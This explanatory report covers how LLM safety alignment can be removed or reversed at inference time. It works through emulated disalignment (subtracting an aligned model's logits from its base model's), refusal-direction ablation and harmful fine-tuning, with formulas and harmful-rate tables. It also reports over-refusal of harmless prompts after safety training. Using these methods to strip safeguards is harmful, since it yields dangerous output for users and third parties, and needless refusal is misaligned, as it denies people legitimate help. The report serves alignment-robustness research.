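# Reversing safety alignment at inference time with logit and activation arithmetic

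## How safety training changes a model, and what open weights expose

Safety alignment trains a language model to decline harmful requests while still helping with ordinary ones. Developers apply it to a base model, which has usually learned only to predict text, to produce an aligned model. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights, the same billions of numbers that store its knowledge of grammar and chemistry. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it can also change its calculations while it generates text, for instance by adding another model's output scores to its own or by subtracting a vector from its internal state. Without any retraining, this arithmetic can weaken or remove refusals, and in some cases make the model more harmful than the base model was.

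### From activations to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For every token it has read, the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step at layer $l$ for the token in position $i$ as

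$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer is called an activation. Because the layers only add to the residual stream, a vector that an outsider adds at a middle layer becomes part of the same sum, and the later layers process it with the rest.

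After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities. In the notation of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the probability of token $i$ with logit $z_i$ is

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, sets how far the choice may stray from the top-scoring token. The software draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

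Suppose a reply can start with one of three tokens, "Sorry", "Sure" or "The", with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The exponentials of the logits are 7.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 11.1, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a second model's logits of 0, 2 and 0 raises the logit of "Sure" from 1 to 3, which multiplies its exponential by 7.4, from 2.7 to 20.1. After softmax, "Sure" has a probability of 0.71 and "Sorry" 0.26. Adding logits therefore multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token, and softmax rescales the products to sum to one. Before this rescaling, subtracting logits divides the probabilities, and doubling logits squares them. Log probabilities work as well as logits because they differ only by a constant that the rescaling cancels.

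Each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an intervention that changes the first word from "Sorry" to "Sure" also changes the input the model uses to predict every later word.

### What safety training changes

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses, including refusals. Many then add preference optimisation, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. The resulting aligned model normally has the same architecture and vocabulary as its base model but somewhat different weights.

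Researchers report three measures of a model's safety. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, which researchers often estimate by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". The harmful rate is the share of responses that a judge, usually another model, classes as harmful. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a judge scores the output as an answer. Judges disagree, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

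Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) did the safety training themselves in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, so their before-and-after comparison is fairly clean. They trained each of three base models, with eight or nine billion parameters, in three ways: by imitation, by imitation of responses that first reason about whether the request is safe, and by a preference method called ORPO. Each cell below gives two percentages. The first is the attack success rate on 420 harmful prompts, some direct and some disguised. The second is the over-refusal rate, the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model declined.

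| Model | Base | Imitation | Imitation with reasoning | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

After safety training, models give far fewer harmful answers, but eight of the nine trained models also refuse more harmless prompts. The exception, Gemma trained with reasoning, still answered 38.6% of a separate set of 2,000 adversarial prompts. Training makes refusals more probable in certain contexts, but those contexts have no sharp boundary, so models can refuse harmless prompts and answer harmful ones. No separate component inspects the request and blocks the reply.

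Base models already refuse some harmful instructions, though less often than chat models. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both groups refused about 3% of harmless instructions. Two of the three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include chatbot refusals. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on older data and still refused about half of the harmful instructions, though many of its refusals were blunt claims that it could not understand or do the task. Base models' refusal rates also vary considerably with small changes to the prompt, so the exact 48% deserves little weight. Still, safety training seems to amplify a tendency that begins in pretraining.

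In at least some models, safety training does more than amplify what the base model already has. Kissane and colleagues used a direction in activation space from the chat versions of Qwen and Gemma to make the base models refuse or stop refusing. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the opposite transfer, from base to aligned models, and found that it had limited success because training had changed the direction.

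Much of the change that safety training makes is in the first few words of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which had no safety training, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama gave harmful output 68.6% of the time and Gemma 85.4%. When the researchers forced each reply to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates dropped to 2.1% and 1.0%, because the models had already learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

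The same researchers then measured how far the aligned models had moved from their bases at each position in a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Once the reply contained a few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned models' rate of harmful output rose from near zero to over 50%. In *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) saw the same decline in divergence between Llama-2 chat models and a copy they had fine-tuned to answer malicious questions. The safe and unsafe models shared more than half of their ten most likely tokens,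 and the overlap grew as the reply went on.

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to how training distributes its corrections. If a model gives the right next token a probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit has size $1-p$, which is 0.9 when $p$ is 0.1 but only 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A base model that has read "I cannot" finds the rest of the refusal easy to predict, so the later tokens produce small gradients and training mostly changes the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for models that are nearly certain of every late token. Real models are less certain, and in the two Llama base models they measured, the probability rose sharply after the opening tokens but levelled off around 0.5. That is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do, so the measurements support a weaker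 form of the argument than the theorem.

Safety alignment is not shallow in every model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current models as shallow, but it trains a model to assess the request before committing to a reply, and with this training the aligned and unaligned versions diverge most near the decision. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their divergence from the base model stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. Results on Llama-2 may therefore not carry over to models with this kind of training.

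Safety training seems to leave the underlying knowledge largely in place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically learns a thin "wrapper" over existing capabilities, which a little further training can revive. The wrapper also leaves a legible trace. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, subtract a base model's logits from those of its fine-tuned version,

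$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\mathrm{FT}}(x) - \ell^v_{\mathrm{B}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v(x)$ is the logit of token $v$ after the text $x$. The tokens with the largest differences often pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated web text. Kocher and colleagues built this as an auditing tool. But a difference that records what training did is also a quantity that someone can add or subtract, and when the training in question was safety training, the subtraction works against it.

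### What each level of access permits

How much of this arithmetic a person can do depends on what the system lets them see and change. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box access (some internal information, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune). Each level includes the ones below it. For example, anyone with the weights can compute the log probabilities, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. For this report, it helps to split grey-box access in two.

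| Access | Where it occurs | Arithmetic it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Chat products, many interfaces to reasoning models | None |
| A few token probabilities, sometimes with a bias setting | Some commercial interfaces | Fixed additions to the logits of chosen tokens |
| Full logits | Open-weight models | Adding and subtracting the logits of models that share a vocabulary |
| Activations and weights | Open-weight models | All of the above, plus steering vectors, directional ablation and permanent edits |

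Commercial interfaces are in the first two rows. According to a survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026), the documented limit for OpenAI, Google's Gemini and DeepSeek is at most 20 top log probabilities per token. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20. Reasoning models tend to return fewer. Microsoft's guide to the OpenAI reasoning models it hosts lists log probabilities as unsupported, and a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message to the same effect.

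Some closed interfaces allow limited logit arithmetic. Microsoft's reference describes a `logit_bias` setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. The user fixes the number in advance, so it cannot change with the context as a second model's logits would. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) shows that a user who can bias tokens and see the top $k$ log probabilities can also reconstruct the full distribution in $v/(k-1)$ calls, where $v$ is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $k = 20$, this takes more than 5,000 calls per token of text, so generating whole replies this way is very expensive.

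Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, from Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a developer who keeps a model behind an interface can filter inputs and outputs, check who its users are and withdraw a release. Once the weights are public, they write, safety training is the only mitigation that still applies, and nobody can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also judges safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

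Running the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits who can exploit them. Tse and colleagues expect the risk from frontier models to concentrate among well-resourced actors, but they add that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else. Access to the weights also has large benefits for defence, and Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous outside audits need it.

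### Removal, reversal and the older attacks

Removal is an intervention that stops a model from refusing requests. Reversal makes a model more harmful than its base model. Suppose a base model gives harmful responses to 20 requests in 100 and its aligned version to 2. An intervention that raises the number to 20 has undone the safety training, while one that raises it to 35 has reversed the training's effect.

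The comparison is hard to interpret because base models often ramble or miss the point of a question. An aligned model that has merely lost its refusals may therefore score as more harmful because it follows instructions better. Responses to innocent requests give a sharper test, since there is no refusal to remove. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Emulated Disalignment*, using safe queries from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. Under a system prompt that told it to be malicious, the Llama-2 base model produced harmful responses 8.0% of the time, according to one classifier. When the researchers pushed its token probabilities away from those of the aligned chat model, the figure rose to 22.7%. Their method needs the full token distributions of both models, so it depends on the release of a base model alongside its aligned version.

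Prompt-based jailbreaks change a model's input but not its weights or how it calculates its output. The attacker disguises a request or appends a string that the model handles badly. These attacks require only text access, so attackers can also use them against closed models.

Fine-tuning on harmful data changes the weights. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 pairs of harmful instructions and answers, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. Such short fine-tuning takes little compute for a small model, but it requires examples of harmful answers and enough hardware to compute gradients, which is a lot of hardware for a model of 70 billion parameters. The simplest forms of inference-time arithmetic avoid both requirements. Arditi and colleagues, for example, needed only harmful and harmless instructions, with no harmful answers or gradient-based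 training.

Methods that change a model's weights and methods that intervene during generation partly overlap. Zhao and colleagues steer a large model with the logits of a small one that they fine-tuned to be unsafe. Arditi and colleagues show that deleting a direction from every activation is mathematically equivalent to a one-time edit of the weights, so the same change can be released as a modified model that anyone can download.

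## Reversing alignment by contrasting an aligned model with its base model

Zhou and colleagues introduced emulated disalignment, which uses the difference between an aligned model's logits and its base model's to push outputs in the opposite direction from safety training. The method shifts the base model's next-token distribution away from the aligned model's and samples from the result. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

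The method involves no training. Its justification is that sampling this way approximates sampling from a base model fine-tuned to do as badly as possible on the objective that produced the aligned model.

### Recovering the reward behind an aligned model

The mathematics comes from Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They wanted to separate what a model learns in pretraining from what it learns in fine-tuning, and their technique, emulated fine-tuning, mostly served to let small models guide large ones. It treats fine-tuning as a trade-off. Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response, and $r(x,y)$ a reward, a number that is high for responses the developer wants. The aligned model is the distribution $\pi$ over responses that maximises

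$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term favours high-reward responses, and the second penalises moving away from the base model. A coefficient $\beta$ normally sets the strength of this penalty. Dividing the whole objective by $\beta$ moves the coefficient into the reward, so weakening the penalty is equivalent to scaling up the reward.

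This maximum has an exact solution. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$, so the two terms combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right] = \log Z(x) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{align}})$$

where

$$\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$$

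and $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)}$ over all responses. Nothing in $Z(x)$ depends on the choice of $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best choice is the one that makes the divergence zero, which is $\pi_{\mathrm{align}}$ itself. In other words, alignment multiplies the base model's probability for each response by $e^{r}$ and rescales.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

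$$r(x,y) = \log\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so the difference in log probabilities equals the reward up to that constant. Researchers call this difference the implicit reward because anyone with both models can compute it without the developer's reward function or training data.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that the identity applies to any fine-tuned model, whether or not reinforcement learning produced it, since one can always define a reward by this formula. It would hold equally for a model fine-tuned to answer in rhyme. The implicit reward therefore covers everything that fine-tuning changed, including chat format, tone and the habit of following instructions, and it takes an experiment to find out how much of it concerns safety. Zhou and colleagues tested this on harmful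 queries from Anthropic's dataset, which pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. In the model families they examined, the implicit reward was consistently higher for the safe responses than for the harmful ones. They compared the lowest 15% of the reward distributions, so the result mostly shows that the reward penalises the worst responses.

### Flipping the sign

To find the opposite of the aligned model, keep the price for moving away from the base and replace the reward $r$ by $-\alpha r$, where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how hard to push. The same algebra gives

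$$\pi_{\mathrm{disalign}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,e^{-\alpha r} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\right)^{-\alpha} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

The constant $\log Z(x)$ drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. In terms of logits, the formula takes the base model's logits and subtracts $\alpha$ times the change that alignment training made to them: $z_{\mathrm{base}} - \alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{align}} - z_{\mathrm{base}})$.

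The models all lie on a line parameterized by $\alpha$, with the aligned model at −1 and the base model at 0. Raising $\alpha$ from −1 to 0 gradually undoes the safety training, and positive values go past the base model and reverse the alignment. Positive values amount to a negative weight on the alignment objective, which matters for systems that let users set such weights.

Suppose there are three possible next tokens after a harmful request: one that begins a refusal, one that hedges and one that complies. The table shows the formula applied to them with $\alpha = 0.5$.

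| | Refuse | Hedge | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Aligned model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Implicit reward, log(aligned / base) | 1.50 | −1.32 | −3.22 |
| Multiplier, $e^{-0.5r}$ | 0.47 | 1.94 | 5.00 |
| Base × multiplier | 0.09 | 0.58 | 2.50 |
| After rescaling | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.79 |

The aligned model complies 2% of the time and the base model 50%, but the combination complies 79% of the time. Safety training cut the probability of complying by a factor of 25, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula multiplies the base model's probability by 5, the square root of 25. If more thorough training had left the aligned model with probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, the same $\alpha$ would have raised compliance to 86%.

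### Why the per-token version is inexact

The derivation so far concerns complete responses. Sampling from it directly would mean comparing every possible response, which is impossible in practice. Zhou and colleagues therefore borrow a shortcut from Mitchell and colleagues and apply the formula to one token at a time:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{emulated}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\mathrm{align}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{\alpha}}$$

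Here $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written. Multiplying these ratios over all the tokens would give the correct ratio for the whole response, but each step also rescales its probabilities to sum to one. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, write the rescaling factor as $Z_\alpha(h)$, where $h$ is the text so far. Because this factor varies with $h$, the errors do not cancel.

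The problem appears even in a two-token response. Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and both models give the openings A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the models assign the same probabilities to the next token. After B, the base model gives two possible continuations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Summing the squared base probabilities divided by the aligned ones gives 1 for the continuations of A and $0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78$ for those of B. The exact distribution therefore opens with B with probability $2.78/3.78$, or 74%. The per-token version opens with B only half the time, because both models assign the same probabilities to the first token and the formula leaves them unchanged. It favours a harmful token when that token could come next, but it does not favour openings that could lead to one later.

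Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that theory puts only a loose bound on the loss, which depends partly on where in a response the two models disagree. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports that, for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models is about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at late ones. The largest corrections therefore come at the opening, where the per-token formula captures them directly. But 0.5 per token over a few hundred tokens adds up to far more than the opening contributes, so the approximation could still be poor for long responses, and the support for it is mainly empirical.

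### What the harmful-rate tests measured

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama-1 with Vicuna, Llama-2 with Llama-2-chat, Mistral with Mistral Instruct, and Alpaca with Beaver. Alpaca is a base model only in that it lacks safety training, since its developers made it by training Llama-1 to follow instructions. The researchers drew 200 safe and 200 harmful queries from each of three sources: Anthropic's dataset, ToxicChat (a collection of real conversations with chatbots), and OpenAI's evaluation set for content moderation. They sampled responses with five random seeds.

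Two automatic judges classified the responses. OpenAI's moderation tool uses only the response, while Llama Guard, a safety classifier, also uses the query. Each pair has 12 harmful rates, one for each combination of the three sources, two kinds of query and two judges. The table gives their averages in per cent.

| Family | Aligned model, malicious prompt | Base model, malicious prompt | Base model contrasted with itself | Emulated disalignment | Ratio to prompted base |
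|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 | 1.7 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 1.8 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 | 2.1 |

According to the abstract, emulated disalignment doubles the harmfulness of pretrained models. On these averages, harmfulness doubles only for Alpaca and rises by 64% to 76% for the other three.

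The averages also combine rather different results for safe and harmful queries. The following percentages for the prompted base model and emulated disalignment show the two kinds of query separately, averaged over sources and judges as before.

| Family | Harmful queries | Safe queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 32 → 43 | 7 → 22 |
| Llama-2 | 32 → 46 | 11 → 28 |
| Mistral | 27 → 38 | 3 → 16 |
| Alpaca | 42 → 62 | 13 → 53 |

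On harmful queries, which a misuser would presumably send, the rate rises by a third to a half. On safe queries it roughly triples or more. The derivation does not predict the rise on safe queries, because the safety-trained model's reward for an ordinary request is mostly about being helpful, so minimising it should mainly make the response useless. Zhou and colleagues attribute the rise to the malicious system prompt they gave the base model, which sometimes leads it to start a harmful remark even when the query is innocent. The contrast can then amplify the harmful material already in the text.

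The base model received that prompt both when it ran alone and when it was combined with the aligned model in emulated disalignment. Running it alone is the same as setting $\alpha$ to 0, so the comparison with this baseline isolates what the aligned model's probabilities add to the prompt's effect. A base model with the prompt is probably also harder to beat than one without it, which strengthens the case that the method does more than remove safety training.

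However, the aligned model ran with its default prompt, so the two models differed in their instructions as well as their training, while the implicit-reward identity assumes that both see the same input. A further baseline, which contrasts the maliciously prompted base model with the same base model under a benign prompt, helps to separate the two effects. This contrast alone produced about a seventh of the total rise for Mistral, roughly half for the two Llama families and two-thirds for Alpaca. These shares are rough because the effects of prompt and training may not simply add up. Giving the benign version five examples of good, safe answers did not close the gap to emulated disalignment, which suggests that safety training supplies something that prompting cannot easily replace.

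Emulated disalignment had the highest harmful-response rate in 43 of the 48 comparisons. The five exceptions were all on harmful queries scored by OpenAI's moderation tool. For example, with Llama-1 on OpenAI's own queries, the tool's rate was 40.0% for the prompted base model and 35.3% for emulated disalignment, while Llama Guard's rate rose from 39.8% to 51.5%. A judge that ignores the query can flag hostile language and miss a calmly worded harmful answer, so the results may differ because the style of the responses changed.

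The method's practical benefit to an attacker is less clear than the table suggests. Anyone who can run it already has the less safe of the two models, as Reichherzer and colleagues note about their own version of the arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues put five harmful question-and-answer pairs into the prompt, the base models of the Llama-1, Llama-2 and Mistral families gave harmful responses about as often as emulated disalignment did without the examples. Combining the examples with the contrast raised the rate further. The extra risk is therefore the gap between emulated disalignment and a well-prompted base model, which is real but smaller than the gap between emulated disalignment and the aligned model.

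### When the push is too strong

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the harmful rate typically rose and then fell as $\alpha$ increased, and the pattern was the same for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The responses first became repetitive and then turned into strings of meaningless characters, which neither judge counts as harmful. The researchers compare this to reward over-optimisation, in which a model trained too hard on an imperfect reward produces outputs that score well but are bad.

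Adding a fourth token to the three-token example shows how this can happen. The new token is gibberish, with a probability of one in a thousand under the base model and one in a million under the aligned model, and the compliance token's probability is reduced to make room for it. Because the aligned model is less likely to produce gibberish, the formula treats gibberish as something that training suppressed, just like compliance. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the gibberish token still has a probability of only 1%, but at $\alpha = 2$ it has 76%, and compliance has dropped to 24%. Training reduced the probability of gibberish by a factor of 1,000 and that of compliance by a factor of 25, and a large enough $\alpha$ always favours the token with the larger factor.

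Mitchell and colleagues had noticed a related weakness in emulated fine-tuning. Probability ratios can become enormous for very unlikely tokens that the models predict badly. When they limited the reweighting to plausible tokens, the models' output improved slightly.

The same value of $\alpha$ also has different effects on different pairs of models. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 study by the interpretability company Goodfire, recommends scaling $\alpha$ to the size of the difference in logits, which grows during training. Alpaca tolerated a larger $\alpha$ than the other three base models, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its earlier training on instructions. They chose one value per family by trial and error on fewer than 50 queries of their own, none from the evaluation sets. The main results are therefore not the highest possible, and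 the Llama-2 pair reached 42.2% instead of 37.0% in a separate test with a different $\alpha$.

### Stronger alignment and the potential for harm

More broadly, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the more effort developers put into making a model safe, the more harm it could do if someone reverses the alignment. The four model pairs are a poor test of this because they differ in many other ways, so the researchers built a set of models that differed only in how strongly they were aligned.

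The researchers started with a base model trained to imitate both the preferred and the rejected responses in Anthropic's dataset. From it they trained seven aligned models with direct preference optimisation, which uses such pairs. Each model had a different penalty $\beta$ for moving away from the base model, and the largest penalty was 64 times the smallest. They also trained seven models on the reversed preferences, a method they call direct disalignment, and applied emulated disalignment to each aligned model at five values of $\alpha$. A separate reward model then scored the safety of the responses to harmful queries.

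Over most of the range, the safer the aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version became. With $\alpha$ at 1, emulated and direct disalignment should match in theory, but the emulated version was more harmful. Zhou and colleagues had expected the opposite because of the per-token approximation. One possible reason for the result is that real training does not reach the optimum that the formula describes.

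The pattern did not hold for the most strongly aligned models. Emulated disalignment was much less effective than direct disalignment on these models, and values of $\alpha$ above 1 widened the gap. The reversed models tended to give very short responses, which left little room for harm. A smaller $\alpha$ still worked on these models. Zhou and colleagues suspect that very harmful responses require planning across a whole sequence, which a token-by-token method cannot do.

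The reward model in this experiment was trained on the same preference dataset as the aligned models, so its score was nearly the same quantity that the method was designed to minimise. This makes a clear-cut result more likely. A low score also means that a response resembles responses that people rejected in that dataset, many of which are rude or foolish but not dangerous.

The derivation itself raises a more basic doubt about the lesson. Write $r^*$ for the underlying preference for safe responses, so that the reward for a model trained with price $\beta$ is $r^*/\beta$. Substituting this into the formula for the reversed model gives

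$$\pi_{\mathrm{disalign}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{base}}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,r^*\right)$$

The result depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$ only through the ratio $\alpha/\beta$, so halving $\beta$, which makes the alignment stronger, has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. At a fixed $\alpha$, stronger alignment must therefore produce a more harmful reversal, but an attacker with a weakly aligned model can match it with a larger $\alpha$. In this idealised setting, stronger alignment lowers the $\alpha$ an attacker needs but does not increase the greatest harm they can reach. Testing the claim about potential would require comparing the highest harmful rates that each aligned model allows at any $\alpha$, rather than the rates at a fixed $\alpha$.

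Reichherzer and colleagues come close to that comparison, but they tested for insecure code instead of refusals. They fine-tuned the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret tokens without its running time revealing anything about them. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, which a parser can detect without any judgement about harm. They then extrapolated past the base model using the same formula as emulated disalignment, which they cite. Two thousand samples from either the base or the fine-tuned model usually contained no failures. At one setting well past the base, a batch of 1,024 samples contained 124 failures (12%), and at higher settings the rate rose further before levelling off.

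They then compared six fine-tunes of the same base model on the same prompt, three trained towards secure code and three towards insecure code. The fine-tunes with more training needed a smaller $\alpha$ to reach a given failure rate, as the formula predicts. But when they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model, the six curves roughly coincided over a range in which the rate varied by a factor of about 10,000. The failure rate depended on the distance from the base model, and the strength of the original training only determined how large an $\alpha$ was needed to reach that distance. The test used only one prompt with a one-line answer, and refusal training affects a far wider range of behaviour, but the test still favours the deflationary reading of Zhou and colleagues' result.

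Stronger alignment might also matter because it could give a cleaner contrast with the base model, which an attacker can push further before the text becomes incoherent. A weakly aligned model differs from its base partly by accident, and a large $\alpha$ amplifies those accidental differences along with the effects of safety training. West and Aydin (2024) make a similar general argument in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion article with no experiments. They write that alignment teaches a model to distinguish good behaviour from bad more sharply, and that once this distinction is separate from everything else the model represents, it becomes easier to invert without side effects. They extend the argument to activations, prompts and separate models that rewrite an aligned model's output, and call for others to test the idea.

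Zhou and colleagues' experiments on real models provide a small check. Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca share a vocabulary, so the researchers could contrast each base model with the aligned model of another family, keeping $\alpha$ the same throughout.

| Base model | Contrasted with Vicuna | Contrasted with Llama-2-chat | Contrasted with Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 31.8 |
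| Alpaca | 42.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 |

Llama-2-chat was explicitly optimised for safety, whereas Vicuna became cautious through the conversations it was trained on. Contrasting with Llama-2-chat gave a higher harmful rate than contrasting with Vicuna on all three base models, but by only 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Beaver, which also had training aimed at safety, gave the lowest rate on the two Llama models and the highest on Alpaca, the model its developers had started from. How well the aligned model matches the base seems to matter at least as much as how much safety training it had.

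*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested a different way of undoing alignment: fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Of the 12 open models tested, only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so consistently. Models with stronger initial alignment degraded more, with a correlation of −0.60 that held after adjusting for size. This result is consistent with the claim about stronger alignment but only weakly supports it. A model that starts out better has further to fall, so a larger drop does not mean that it ended up worse than the others, and fine-tuning on bad examples is a different operation from subtracting an aligned model's logits.

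### Later tests of the same arithmetic

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the harmful-rate tests on chat models from 2025 or 2026. The figures for emulated disalignment still come from small models of the Llama-2 period, which had simpler safety training than current models. However, several later studies have used the same arithmetic for other purposes and show that parts of it carry over.

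In May 2026 Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of a recent chat model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a copy with its refusal direction removed. They tested the mixtures on 200 harmful prompts. Refusals weakened smoothly and predictably as the share of the altered copy increased, with the logarithm of the compliance rate rising roughly linearly until the model complied about half the time. The mixtures went no further than the altered copy itself, so the experiment covers the removal of refusals but not the effect of extrapolating past that copy.

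Goodfire extrapolated in the opposite direction, past the fine-tuned model, to find bad behaviour that training had introduced by accident. Its researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of it bad, and asked an unrelated question about a marriage. About one response in 10,000 was harmful. Amplifying the difference between the original and fine-tuned models raised this to one in 30, and the responses remained coherent. The same subtraction can also make a model safer. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a copy of a protein-generating model on toxic proteins, then pushes the original's logits away from the copy's. It uses the emulated disalignment formula, with the toxic copy in place of the aligned model.

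Amplified failures can differ in kind from a model's ordinary ones. Reichherzer and colleagues also tested longer pieces of code that can go wrong in several ways. For some tasks, nearly all of a model's natural failures appeared among the amplified ones, and for others almost none did. A reversed chat model may likewise produce kinds of harmful text that its base model rarely would, so the rate of harmful output alone is weak evidence of which harms have become more likely.

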